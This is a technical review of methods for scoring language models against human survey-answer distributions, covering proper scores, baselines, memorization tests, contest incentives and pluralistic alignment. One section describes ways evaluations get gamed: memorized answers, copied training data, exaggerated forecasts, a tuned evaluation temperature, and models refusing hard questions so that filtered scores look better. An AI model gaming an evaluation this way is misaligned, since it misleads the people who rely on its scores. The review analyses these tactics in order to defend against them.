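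However, a p-value doesn't measure the size of the mismatch. If the model's probabilities are known, about 25 respondents to the 60/30/10 question give an 80% chance of rejecting the uniform model. A model that answers 58/31/11 takes about 5,000 respondents to reject with the same probability. A test can therefore fail to reject a poor model if the survey is small, and will reject a model accurate enough for any practical use if the survey is large enough. For the same reason, rejection rates can't show which groups a model represents worst unless the groups have similar numbers of respondents.

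### How many respondents is a model worth?

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, express a model's error as a number of people. Their method uses a set of questions that people have already answered:

1. For each question, collect k simulated answers and calculate a confidence interval from them, widened by a fixed factor C.
2. Check how often the intervals miss the human result.
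3. Increase k until they miss too often. The largest acceptable k, divided by C, estimates how many people the model is worth.

More simulated answers make the interval narrower, but they don't correct the model's bias. In the paper's illustration, 40% of people would say yes, but the model answers yes 60% of the time. Intervals based on 18 or more simulated answers are too narrow to include the true figure.

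A poll of 96 people has a margin of error of ten percentage points when the shares are near 50%. A model that comes within ten points of the truth on 95% of such questions is therefore about as informative as 96 respondents. If the error is 20 points, the model is only as informative as about 24. Huang and colleagues compare such a model to a call center with a hidden, fixed staff of that size, where a user can call a thousand times but never learn more than the staff know.

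The human data limit what this method can detect. With the simplest 95% intervals, even a perfect model would appear equivalent to a human sample at most about three quarters the size of the one that answered each question, because the human results contain sampling error. The estimated sample size also applies only to questions similar to those used for calibration. In the paper's test on opinion surveys, the intervals were for an average score on a five-point scale, and a model can match the average while getting the spread of answers wrong.

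### People as the baseline

Another way to interpret a model's distance from people is to compare it with how far people are from one another. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues made a similar comparison for climate models, using two reconstructions of the same historical weather. Three of 15 models were about as close to the reconstructions as the reconstructions were to each other, which is the best one could reasonably hope for.

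Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration*, did the same with annotators. Several people labeled passages from speeches by the kind of solidarity or hostility to migrants they expressed. The researchers compared the distribution of these labels with the votes of three language models:

| Comparison | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon |
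|---|---|---|
| People and other people | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| People and three models together | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| People and one model | 0.57–0.59 | 0.48–0.50 |
| People and shuffled model labels | 0.75 | 0.69 |

People differed from one another almost as much as they differed from the three models together. A score of 0.49 would look very poor without the first row for comparison.

The result doesn't show that the models were nearly as good as another group of people, because the human and model comparisons use different numbers of votes. The human baseline splits the annotators into two small groups, whereas the models' votes are compared with those of all the annotators. Suppose five people label an item whose true distribution is 60/30/10. The votes of two of them would differ from those of the other three by 0.43 on average, while three independent votes from a perfect model would differ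 from those of all five by only 0.35. A perfect set of models should therefore beat the human baseline, so models that score slightly worse than the baseline have more room for improvement than it seems. A fair baseline would use equal numbers of votes on both sides.

A low baseline is useful too. In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) simulated a Korean experiment on buying instant noodles and compared the models with the pooled human distribution, which ignores the experimental conditions. No model beat this baseline at reproducing how many packs people bought, even though some matched the human averages well.

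### Comparing two models

Averaging the difference between two models' losses on the same respondents is enough to tell which model is better. The faithful model's Brier score is better than the truncated one's by 0.015. Scoring both models on the same people, it takes about 144 respondents for that gap to be twice its standard error. Scoring each model on a different set of people, it takes about 5,500 per model, because some of the difference then comes from who answered.

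This difference can be positive or negative, so its confidence interval can include zero. An interval for a distance is less reliable. The usual bootstrap recalculates the distance on many samples drawn at random, with replacement, from the original respondents, which adds noise to the sampling noise already present. For a perfect model with 100 respondents, the resampled distances would average about 0.07, and the interval would almost never include the true value of zero.

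Related answers also carry less information than independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) uses another formula from Kish, n_eff = k/(1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of votes and φ is their average correlation. Nine language-model judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39 were worth 2.2 independent ones. The same formula applies to questions within a topic. If a survey has 20 topics with 50 questions each, and a model's errors within a topic have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 questions are worth about 170 independent ones.

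The remedy is to resample whole clusters instead of single answers. Rennard and Xypolopoulos resampled entire survey waves because the questions in a wave share respondents and dates. They had 15 waves for most models, and leaving out any one barely changed the main results. They had only two waves for the two newest models, too few to resample, so they resampled the 143 questions instead. The resulting intervals show how much the result depends on the choice of questions, but not how much it would change in another wave.

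## What can still be gamed when the score is proper?

Under a strictly proper score, every model distribution other than q has a higher expected loss when the outcomes come from q. Bröcker and Smith point out in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts* (2006) that this is a property of the formula alone, so anyone can check it before collecting data. It therefore doesn't guarantee anything about how an evaluator collects the data or what a developer wants. Honesty is the best strategy for a developer who wants the lowest average loss if the outcomes are fresh draws from q, every draw counts, and the distribution being scored is the one users will get, but each of these conditions can fail.

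### When the model has seen the answers

Suppose 100 respondents split 57/34/9 although the population splits 60/30/10. Compared with a model that predicts the population split, a model that memorized the published result has a Brier loss 0.0026 lower on those respondents and 0.0026 higher on new respondents. That gain is tiny. The larger problem is that a score on a memorized result doesn't measure how well the model would predict the answers to a question that no pollster has asked yet.

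Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, found a result that may reflect memorization. They count a model as worth r respondents if its average squared error equals that of a random sample of r people. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents on 21 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running and widely cited US survey, but only 13 to 79 on six other survey programs. To guard against memorization, they added 250 questions from polls conducted after all sixteen of their models were trained. The models were worth 7 to 49 respondents on these questions, and their ranking was almost the same as on the older surveys (rank correlation 0.98). If memorization occurred, it inflated particular scores much more than it changed the ranking.

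Asking a model whether it remembers a survey is a weak check. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), three models responded on every attempt that they couldn't recall the published results. Models also declined in all 180 calls of a similar test in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026), which then compared estimates with and without the survey's name in the prompt. For one item, being a victim of crime, the human figure was 3.9%, and the estimates were 8.4% without the name and 10.1% with it. The models evidently weren't copying a stored table, but they could still have been adjusting a partly remembered figure.

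Training cutoff dates are also unreliable. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023. When told in a prompt that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a presidential meeting that month. The answer may have been a guess, since news reports had already discussed the visit in October. A model's release date is a safer limit. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) goes further by using questions about simulated game worlds whose outcomes stay private.

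### Copying training examples

Because a training set is a sample from q, a generator that picks at random from n stored training texts produces output that a distance between samples can barely distinguish from real writing. If the kernel gives every text a similarity of 1 with itself and is never negative, the generator's expected squared MMD from the target is at most 1/n. With a million stored texts, the bound is 0.000001, whereas the best trained diffusion model in Jiang and colleagues' benchmark had a Kernel Text Discrepancy, also a squared MMD, of 0.026.

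If the evaluator uses the training set as the reference, a model that copies its training texts can score better than a perfect model. Held-out references remove this advantage, but they don't expose the copying, because the copied texts are as typical as any other real texts. Held-out likelihood exposes both this model and the lookup table of training images that Theis and colleagues describe.

People do copy training data when they can win money by doing so. Bai, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *On Training Sample Memorization*, ran a contest on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, in which 924 teams generated pictures of dogs. The score was based on the Fréchet distance, and the submissions with the best distances had memorized the training photos. Some contestants trained a normal-looking image generator to produce one stored photo for each input. The organizers measured the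 average distance from each generated image to its nearest training image. If this average fell below a threshold, they divided the Fréchet distance by it, so an average of 0.1 made the score ten times worse. They also read the code of the top 1,000 submissions, because some copies were altered just enough to escape the penalty.

Among 500 legitimate entries, the Fréchet distance and the distance to the training photos had a correlation above 0.95. Bai and colleagues took this as a sign of widespread unintentional memorization. The correlation alone doesn't show that, because a better model should produce images closer to all real photos, including the ones it was trained on.

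The same confusion affects formal tests for copying. A common one, used in *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* (2025), checks whether generated samples lie closer to the training data than held-out samples do. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, show that a model can fail this test even if it had no access to the training data. Their example is a bell curve somewhat narrower than the real one. Its samples lie near the center, where real points are dense, so they are close to real points, including the training ones.

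Their alternative pools the training and held-out images and shuffles the labels many times. A model that hasn't memorized anything should match the real training images no better than the held-out ones. The narrow bell curve passes this test (p = 0.91), while a model that copies a fifth of its samples fails (p = 0.0005).

The result of a copying test also depends on what the evaluator counts. Majhi and Bagchi tested 24 image generators that copied essentially nothing and four that copied heavily. The common test wrongly flagged 10 of the 24. With shuffled labels, counting how often the nearest real image was a training image still flagged seven, because a model's images can be closer to its training data without reproducing it. Counting only near-duplicates flagged none of the 24 and caught all four copiers. This method needs the training set and a random set of held-out examples from the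 same source, which outside evaluators of commercial language models rarely have.

### When only first place pays

A contestant may accept a higher expected loss to improve her chance of winning. Suppose two people forecast a yes/no event. One believes its probability is 80% and knows that her rival will say 90%. If she reports 80%, she beats him only when the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95%, she wins whenever it happens. Her expected Brier loss rises from 0.32 to 0.365, but her chance of winning rises from 20% to 80%.

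Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, show that a forecaster who wants to beat another should typically exaggerate their probabilities towards zero or one. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, report that the winner of Kaggle's 2017 contest on US college basketball said he had modeled his competitors' likely submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

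Adding questions doesn't make a benchmark harder to game if the answers depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues describe a benchmark on US politics in which most answers depend on an evenly balanced election. In the extreme case where every answer does, a model that gives 50% throughout has a Brier loss of 0.5. A model that puts 100% on the answers that follow from one candidate winning has an expected loss of 1.0, but half the time its loss is zero and it ranks first. They present this as a flaw in the incentives and don't show that any developer has exploited it, so for language models the risk is still theoretical.

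The evidence is better for a related tactic, entering several versions and keeping the best. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites findings that OpenAI, Meta and Google could test multiple variants on chatbot arenas, where users vote between models' answers. If 20 variants are equally good and their scores have independent errors, the highest-scoring one will look, on average, about 1.9 standard errors better than it is.

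Witkowski and colleagues prove that no rule that picks the winner without using chance can make honesty strictly the best policy. Their remedy is a lottery. Each of n contestants gets a reward R between 0 and 1 from a proper score (here, higher is better) and wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (R − the average R of the others)

A contestant can't affect the others' rewards, so she can raise her chance of winning only by raising her own expected reward, which is highest when she reports honestly. In the two-person example, with one minus the squared error as the reward, honestly reporting 80% gives her a 50.5% chance of winning, while reporting 95% gives her 49.4%.

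The drawback is that the prize goes almost at random, since no contestant's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, or 2% with 100 contestants. A second version holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the questions are independent, the most accurate contestant's chance of winning approaches 100% as the number of questions grows. Honesty is only guaranteed to be optimal if contestants also regard the questions as unrelated. Both versions need a bounded reward, which excludes the log score.

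### Choosing the cases afterwards

An evaluator who cares about minority views might score a model only on the respondents who answered C. The faithful model's log loss on them is 2.30, while a model that always answers C has a loss of zero. Milder selection causes a smaller distortion. If half the people who answered A drop out of the data, the best-scoring model predicts 43% A, 43% B and 14% C.

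*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that evaluating forecasts only on extreme outcomes can favor a worse forecast. It compares the best possible forecast with the same forecast plus 2.5. Over all cases, the best forecast had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the shifted one 6.96. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the errors were 2.12 and 1.61, so the shifted forecast scored better. The example uses single-number forecasts, but forecasts in the form of distributions have the same problem.

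Evaluators can safely select cases by something known before the answer, such as the topic or the respondent's age. An evaluator interested in C can also keep every respondent and score the yes/no question "is the answer C?". The faithful model then has an expected Brier loss of 0.18, compared with 1.80 for the model that always predicts C.

### Refusals and unreadable answers

Models sometimes decline to answer or write something that doesn't match any option. Many evaluators drop these outputs and compute shares from the rest. This can change the squared distance from the 60/30/10 target considerably:

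| Outputs in 100 calls | Refusals dropped | Refusals as a fourth answer |
|---|---|---|
| 54 A, 27 B, 9 C, 10 refusals | 0 | 0.015 |
| 30 A, 15 B, 5 C, 50 refusals | 0 | 0.365 |
| 60 A, 30 B, 2 C, 8 refusals | 0.010 | 0.013 |

The first two models get a perfect score if the evaluator drops refusals, although one of them fails to answer half the time. Refusals can also hide a wrong distribution. A model that would answer 50/25/25 has a distance of 0.035 from the target, but if it refuses two thirds of the times it would have answered C, the remaining answers match the 60/30/10 target exactly.

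A model can also improve its score by refusing whole questions. If its squared distance is 0.01 on 80 questions and 0.20 on 20 others, its average is 0.048. If it refuses the 20 hard ones and the evaluator skips them, its average drops to 0.01.

Current practice leaves room for gaming. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) excluded simulated answers that didn't match an option and required only 10% of the simulated answers to each question to be valid. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) excluded from its main analysis the questions that at least one model refused completely. These included the two questions that people most often declined to answer, which asked for their position on the left–right scale and how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment. Such filters tend to remove contentious questions, where a faithful distribution may matter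 most.

Refusals can also fall unevenly across groups. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) studied bias audits, which often use the same filter. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. Putting the refusals back didn't help. The scoring tools that could tell responses apart mostly treated a polite refusal as unbiased, so the group refused more often looked better treated. In a second dataset, the filter at first missed 20 refusals because they contained a curly apostrophe. Correcting this raised the ratio of the two groups' refusal rates from 1.15 to 1.76. All the refusals came from one of three small models, so the study doesn't show how common the pattern is.

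Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate for each group as a separate result. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) counts refusals as an answer, which suits surveys that record human refusals. To compare models, *JudgeSense* (2026) reports one score on the items every model answered and another that treats each refusal as a failure. The second score is needed because a model can remove an item from the first score for all models by refusing it.

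### Tuning to the encoder, the judge or the temperature

An encoder doesn't capture every difference between texts, so a developer can lower the divergence between embeddings by matching only the features it does capture. The clearest evidence comes from image models. Bai and colleagues cite earlier work in which training a model directly on the Inception Score, an older measure of image quality, improved the score but produced unrealistic pictures.

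In one image-generation contest, entrants could see a Fréchet distance computed with one image network, while the final ranking used a different network and additional reference photos. The two distances had a rank correlation of 0.93, but their top fives shared only one entry. Some entrants may have overfitted the visible score, but the two networks could also rank close competitors differently.

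For text, Franca and Tong found that with more sampling steps, the diffusion model ELF-B had a lower generative perplexity than real text, but it also repeated itself more, which increased its energy distance from real text. Ratings from Nemotron, one of their language-model judges, also tended to rise as variety fell. A developer who chose the number of steps by generative perplexity or Nemotron's ratings could therefore make the model worse without intending to game the score. Deliberate training against a text divergence such as MAUVE is also a reasonable worry, but there is much less evidence for it.

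An even simpler way to game the score is to choose the temperature used in the evaluation. Suppose a company serves a model at a temperature of 1, where it answers 78/20/2. At a temperature of 2, the same model answers 60/30/10, which matches the target and would get a perfect score. Users would still get 78/20/2, which has a squared distance of 0.05 from the target. Choosing a temperature is legitimate if the developer does it using questions outside the evaluation and then serves the model at that temperature.

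### Defenses to set up in advance

Most of these problems are easier to prevent than to detect. Franca and Tong ran nearly all their models at the developers' recommended settings, without adjusting them after seeing the scores, and compared every model with the same 1,024 reference texts. Bang and colleagues fixed their whole procedure and then ran it once on two later poll reports with 126 questions, and their main findings held.

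Fresh references protect against memorized answers, but only until developers can train on them, so a benchmark needs a continuing supply. A second encoder is most useful if it is very different from the first and developers don't know which one it is. It loses its value if the evaluator repeatedly publishes scores from it, because developers can then tune to those too.

Franca and Tong recommend checking that any proposed metric ranks trivial generators last. This works for generators that are certain to be bad, such as one that prints a fixed list of common words. Some simple baselines for surveys, however, contain real information. In Bang and colleagues' study, using another population's answer to the same question was worth 10 respondents, while the five open models were worth 6 to 8. Such a baseline shows how much a model must add to be useful.

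Evaluations of text generators should include a trivial baseline that copies training examples at random. Distances between samples would rank this baseline near the top, so an evaluator needs a separate test for copying to rank it last.

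## How well do models reproduce the distribution of human opinions?

Researchers usually measure this by taking multiple-choice questions from a survey, obtaining the model's distribution over the options, and computing its distance from the distribution of respondents' answers, averaged over the questions. Both the method of obtaining the distribution and the choice of distance can affect which model looks best.

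Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, set the pattern with OpinionQA, a collection of 1,498 questions from Pew's polls of US adults. They read the probabilities that a model gave to the option letters, left out the option to refuse, and rescaled the rest to add up to one. They chose the Wasserstein distance because survey answers usually have an order. If every respondent answered "a great deal", total variation would rate a model that always answers "a fair amount" no better than one that always answers "not at all". With N options numbered from 1 to N, the Wasserstein distance is at most N − 1, so they defined

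alignment = 1 − (Wasserstein distance)/(N − 1)

and averaged it over the questions. On most topics, the nine models they tested were about as far from the US public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. Training on human feedback widened the gap. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, for example, gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%.

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen et al., 2023) extended the design to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. It also used option probabilities, but measured similarity as one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance (the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence). The Anthropic model it tested was closest to respondents in the US, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America.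 The model also put far too much probability on a single answer. On a question about whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, whereas 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

### How high is a high score?

Durmus and colleagues note that their method works with any similarity measure. The measures treat concentrated answers very differently, though, as the four imaginary models show when A, B and C are in order on a scale:

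| Model | Alignment (Wasserstein) | Similarity (Jensen–Shannon) | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Truncated | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| Uniform | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Collapsed | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

(Higher is better in the first two columns. The Jensen–Shannon column uses base-2 logarithms.)

Here, a model that gives the same answer every time achieves a respectable-sounding alignment of 0.75. The Wasserstein distance scores this collapsed model the same as the uniform one because most respondents chose A or an option one step away. The other two measures score the collapsed model much worse than the uniform one.

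Papers also differ in whether they report the Jensen–Shannon distance or the divergence. A divergence of 0.01 is a distance of 0.10, so the same result can look ten times better in one paper than in another. Sampling noise and the Wasserstein distance's small-sample bias matter little for national samples of a thousand or more respondents, but both can affect results for small groups.

### Three ways of asking

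Meister and colleagues tested whether the way of asking changes the result. They used questions from OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, plus a new set on how likely people were to read each of 235 books. The models had to represent a particular group, such as Republicans or the people of one country. These are the average total variation distances from the groups' real answers, where lower is better:

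| Way of asking | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentages | 0.229 | 0.244 | 0.291 |
| 30 answers in one reply | 0.278 | 0.328 | 0.318 |
| Option probabilities | 0.550 | 0.495 | 0.455 |
| Option probabilities, temperature adjusted | 0.273 | 0.469 | 0.296 |

The unadjusted option probabilities did worse than giving every option the same probability, which uses no information about the group and scored 0.363. Of the three models, GPT-4 had the most accurate stated percentages but the least accurate option probabilities. Adjusting its temperature halved the error in those probabilities, so much of the error came from overconfidence.

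Some of the gap between stated percentages and 30 written answers is probably sampling noise. Meister and colleagues calculated that even 30 draws from the true human distribution would be at a distance of 0.115 from it. Noise adds less than that to the distance of a model that is already wrong, but it increases the distance only for the written answers.

Meister and colleagues also asked crowd workers to estimate how each group had answered. On the two datasets with this comparison, GPT-4's estimates were closer than the workers', with a distance of 0.204 versus 0.250. The workers are a weak baseline, as Meister and colleagues acknowledge, because people are poor at guessing the opinions of the other political party and nobody would base a survey on such guesses.

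Stated percentages are closer to people's answers than option probabilities under both total variation and the Wasserstein distance, but the gap is smaller under the second. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) tested six mostly newer models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on the same three datasets. Its tables imply an average total variation of 0.288 for stated percentages and 0.507 for option probabilities, a gap of 0.22. With the Wasserstein distance, divided by its maximum, the averages are about 0.155 and 0.245, a gap of 0.09. Option probabilities tend to pile up on one answer next to the most popular one, and the Wasserstein distance treats that as a small error.

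### Results around the world

The same researchers had already used stated percentages to compare models with people in 66 countries and regions. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) asked models 144 questions from the World Values Survey and compared their answers with people's using OpinionQA's alignment score. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest average, 0.862. Alignment varied widely by country. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 0.897 with the United States and 0.786 with Egypt.

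Prompting in a country's own language raised alignment with that country in over 82% of 240 comparisons, whereas Durmus and colleagues had found that translation didn't bring their model closer to the speakers of the language. The studies' models, translations and ways of asking, among other differences, could explain the conflicting results. For GPT-5, switching from English to Chinese raised alignment with China from 0.835 to 0.860, but only from 0.895 to 0.898 when the prompt already told the model to answer as someone from China.

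An average can also hide topics on which models do poorly. In *Mind the Gap*, Shankar, S P and colleagues (2026) compared five models' option probabilities with Pew surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories. The models matched opinion on general social issues fairly well but did worse on religion, especially for minorities. The researchers measured the gap with both the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance. Agreement between them is weak evidence of robustness, because the divergence and the squared Hellinger distance are almost proportional for small errors, and neither considers the order of the answers.

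None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026. Bang and colleagues did test Claude Fable 5.2, which performed much better on one famous US survey than on others.

### Stating a distribution and answering from it

A model's stated percentages can score well against human answers even when the option with the highest percentage is not the one the model is most likely to choose. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu and colleagues found that these two options differed on 37% of World Values Survey questions across three open models answering for particular countries. No measure of distance between the stated percentages and human answers can detect this mismatch.

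Stated percentages were also spread slightly too evenly across the options, while option probabilities were much too concentrated. On an entropy scale where 0 means that one option has all the probability and 1 means that all options are equally likely, human answers averaged 0.77, compared with 0.83 to 0.87 for stated percentages and 0.17 to 0.51 for option probabilities. Neither method was consistently better when the researchers looked only at how close each distribution's top answer was to the most popular human answer. Stated percentages were better mainly because their spread was more realistic.

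Flatness can produce strange rankings. One model, OLMo-3.1-32B, aligned better with Mongolia than with any other country or region except one, although it had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers happen to be spread almost evenly, so any flat distribution resembles them:

| | Mongolia | United States | Myanmar |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo's stated percentages | 0.888 | 0.892 | 0.767 |
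| Equal percentages for every option | 0.863 | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| Difference | 0.025 | 0.092 | 0.017 |

The model predicts Americans' opinions better than equal percentages do, but it does very little better than equal percentages for Mongolians or Burmese. Liu and colleagues (2025) suggested that models might have learned about Mongolia indirectly from regional media, but flatness seems a better explanation. An evaluator who reports the score for equal percentages beside the model's would notice the problem immediately.

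Liu and colleagues propose mixing a model's option probabilities with its stated percentages. Suppose the option probabilities are 95/5/0 and the stated percentages are 30/45/25. A mixture with 20% of the first and 80% of the second is 43/37/20. It has the same top answer as the option probabilities but keeps most of the spread of the stated percentages. Averaged over six models and three datasets, such mixtures raised agreement on the top answer from 71.6% to 95.6%, but total variation distance to the human distribution also rose, from 0.288 to 0.338.

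They score the result by subtracting the distance from the rate of agreement, and here the choice of distance does matter. Stated percentages score higher than option probabilities in six of 18 comparisons with total variation, but in none with the Wasserstein distance. The mixture has the highest average score for all six models with both distances, though its lead is smaller with Wasserstein.

It is unclear who would use the mixture, though. The model neither states it nor answers according to it, so a simulation would need outside software to sample from it. That software could just as easily sample from the stated percentages, which are closer to the distribution of people's answers. The case for following the model's top answer is also strongest when a company always serves that answer, but then the distribution users see collapses to that one answer, whatever probabilities the model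 assigns to the options.

### Matching the crowd but not the individual

*When Synthetic Users Fail* compares asking a model for probabilities with asking it for single answers. The researchers gave a model a real respondent's demographic profile and asked either for that person's answer or for the probability of each option. They then pooled the results for about 100 respondents per question and compared them with the full survey.

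On ten questions from the US General Social Survey, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between model and human answers was 0.011 to 0.023 when the models gave probabilities and 0.056 to 0.090 when they gave single answers. On 16 questions from the World Values Survey, it was 0.037 to 0.046 for probabilities and 0.23 to 0.38 for single answers. The World Values Survey range for probabilities excludes Llama 3.1 8B, which gave unusable output for 85% of those requests. Chance explains little of the gap between the two methods, since 100 answers from a perfect model to a three-option question would give a divergence of only about 0.004. Using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the square root of the divergence, would not change the order of the results.

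These good matches for the whole population didn't carry over to individuals. The researchers compared the models with a simple lookup table, which uses the answers of other real respondents with similar demographics. This is how Claude Sonnet 4.6 did when it gave probabilities:

| | Accuracy | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| US survey: Sonnet | 58.9% | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| US survey: lookup table | 58.9% | 0.81 | 0.50 |
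| World Values Survey: Sonnet | 27.7% | 1.88 | 0.81 |
| World Values Survey: lookup table | 38.8% | 1.85 | 0.74 |

None of the four models beat the table on either survey by any of these measures, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the measure. On the World Values Survey, Sonnet's accuracy was 11 percentage points lower than the table's, while the typical probability it gave to a person's real answer was 15.3%, compared with 15.7% for the table. Accuracy depends only on the top option, so it exaggerates the difference between two predictors that are both very unsure.

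The researchers also measured the distance, in scale steps, between each predicted distribution and the respondent's answer. With one respondent, this is again the Wasserstein distance, which is improper, so the log and Brier scores are better evidence.

The models also exaggerated differences between groups. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. Concentrating answers on the most common option can cause part of this. If 55% of one group and 45% of another say yes, group membership explains 1% of the variation. A model that always gives each group's majority answer raises that to 100%, even though it is right about which way each group leans. The exaggeration remained when the models gave probabilities, and the larger models showed it at least as strongly as the smallest one. A company using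 simulated respondents to choose which customers to target could easily see divisions that don't exist.

### The answer format can reverse a ranking

*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* reports both of the original distances side by side. The researchers took 158 OpinionQA questions about gender and put them to three small models in three formats. Besides the original multiple choice, they asked for a rating of agreement with a statement based on each option, and for free text, which another model then sorted into the original options. Each cell gives the Wasserstein distance, divided by its maximum, and then the Jensen–Shannon distance:

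| Model | Multiple choice | Ratings | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.203 / 0.408 | 0.161 / 0.305 | 0.249 / 0.508 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.226 / 0.407 | 0.122 / 0.220 | 0.272 / 0.475 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.246 / 0.495 | 0.112 / 0.202 | 0.271 / 0.548 |

Gemma is the worst of the three on multiple choice and the best on ratings, under both distances. The rating scores aren't really comparable with the others, because the researchers averaged the ratings for each option and rescaled the averages to add up to one. A model that rated every statement in the middle of the scale would therefore get equal percentages for all options, and equal percentages often score fairly well. Gemma's good rating scores may be due more to this conversion than to any knowledge of public opinion.

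For free text, Mistral is closest to people by the Wasserstein distance and Llama by the Jensen–Shannon distance, and both leads are larger than the uncertainty from resampling the responses. The results may differ because only the Wasserstein distance takes the order of the options into account. They may also differ because the Jensen–Shannon calculation counted refusals as an answer, while the Wasserstein calculation left them out. Refusing more often than people do would therefore worsen a model's score only under the Jensen–Shannon distance.

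The Wasserstein distance, though popular, also suits many of these questions poorly, because only about 40% of them have clearly ordered answers. For example, in a question about women's careers, OpinionQA numbers the options "having children early", "waiting" and "not having children" as 1, 2 and 3, but it makes little sense to treat "waiting" as the midpoint between the other two.

### Training models to match

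Whether a model should match the public is a separate question, but training can bring it closer. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained Llama 3.2 1B on 70% of the OpinionQA questions. The training minimized the log score against the full distribution of human answers, and Jo measured the result with the Wasserstein distance:

| | Average distance |
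|---|---|
| Original model | 0.22 |
| One temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
| Trained model, new questions | 0.13 |
| Best temperature for each question | 0.11 |

The last row isn't a usable method, because it chooses each temperature using the human answers. The trained model came close to its result on held-out questions. A single temperature setting achieved more than half of the improvement, so much of what the model learned may be to spread its answers more. Jo reports only the Wasserstein distance for these questions. Total variation would probably show a larger gain, since it penalizes concentration more.

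Training on one topic also reduced the distance on almost every other topic. The gains were largest between related topics, such as from politics to trust in institutions, which suggests that the model learned something about opinions. The gains on distant topics are harder to interpret without knowing how much a temperature change alone would have reduced the distance.

Open-ended answers were much harder to reproduce. Jo trained the same model on questions from *Family Feud*, a game show based on 100 people's answers to prompts such as "name something people read". Training reduced total variation on new questions only from about 0.74 to 0.67. For a fifth of the new questions, the trained model still gave no answer that matched any human answer.

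The side effects were hard to predict. Training on OpinionQA made the model worse at general-knowledge questions, while training on *Family Feud* made it better at them. But the *Family Feud* model also cut off about one story in three and told jokes without punchlines, probably because it had learned to give very short answers.

Training can also help some groups more than others. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) divided World Values Survey respondents from three countries into 63 groups by country, sex, age and education, and trained each of three models on the five groups it matched worst. For Bielik, a Polish model, this reduced the Wasserstein distance by 16.8%, and all five groups improved. Bielik's worst-matched groups were older Americans before training and older Chinese people afterwards. Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude from a breakdown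 by country that the training moved the error instead of removing it. The change in the worst-matched groups isn't enough to show this, because some groups would rank last even if every group had improved.

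## Should a model match the distribution when the answers express values?

A score measures how close p is to q, but not whether q is the right target. Wu and Bodhwani point out that an accurate picture of public opinion doesn't settle what a system should do with it. In their example about car-free streets, residents split 50/30/20 between expanding them broadly, expanding them with exemptions and keeping current access. A model that matches this split has a distance of zero. It would be useful for simulating the residents, but a resident who asked it for advice would get one of the three opinions at random.

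### Four aims

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three aims for a model that serves people with different values. They object that training on human preferences usually fits the average preference and so treats disagreement as noise. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) similarly contrasts pluralism with aligning models to a "Silicon Valley default". On political topics, AI companies mostly pursue a fourth aim, which is to give a single neutral answer.

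**Distributional pluralism** is the aim of matching how often a population gives each answer. It requires a survey of enough people in that population. A strictly proper score fits this aim directly.

**Overton pluralism** requires one response to present every reasonable answer. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. The response doesn't have to reflect how many people hold each view, so a distance from survey shares is the wrong score. An evaluator needs a list of views that people actually hold, and a check, ideally by those people, that the response represents them. Coverage is the natural score, along with validity, which penalizes views that nobody supports.

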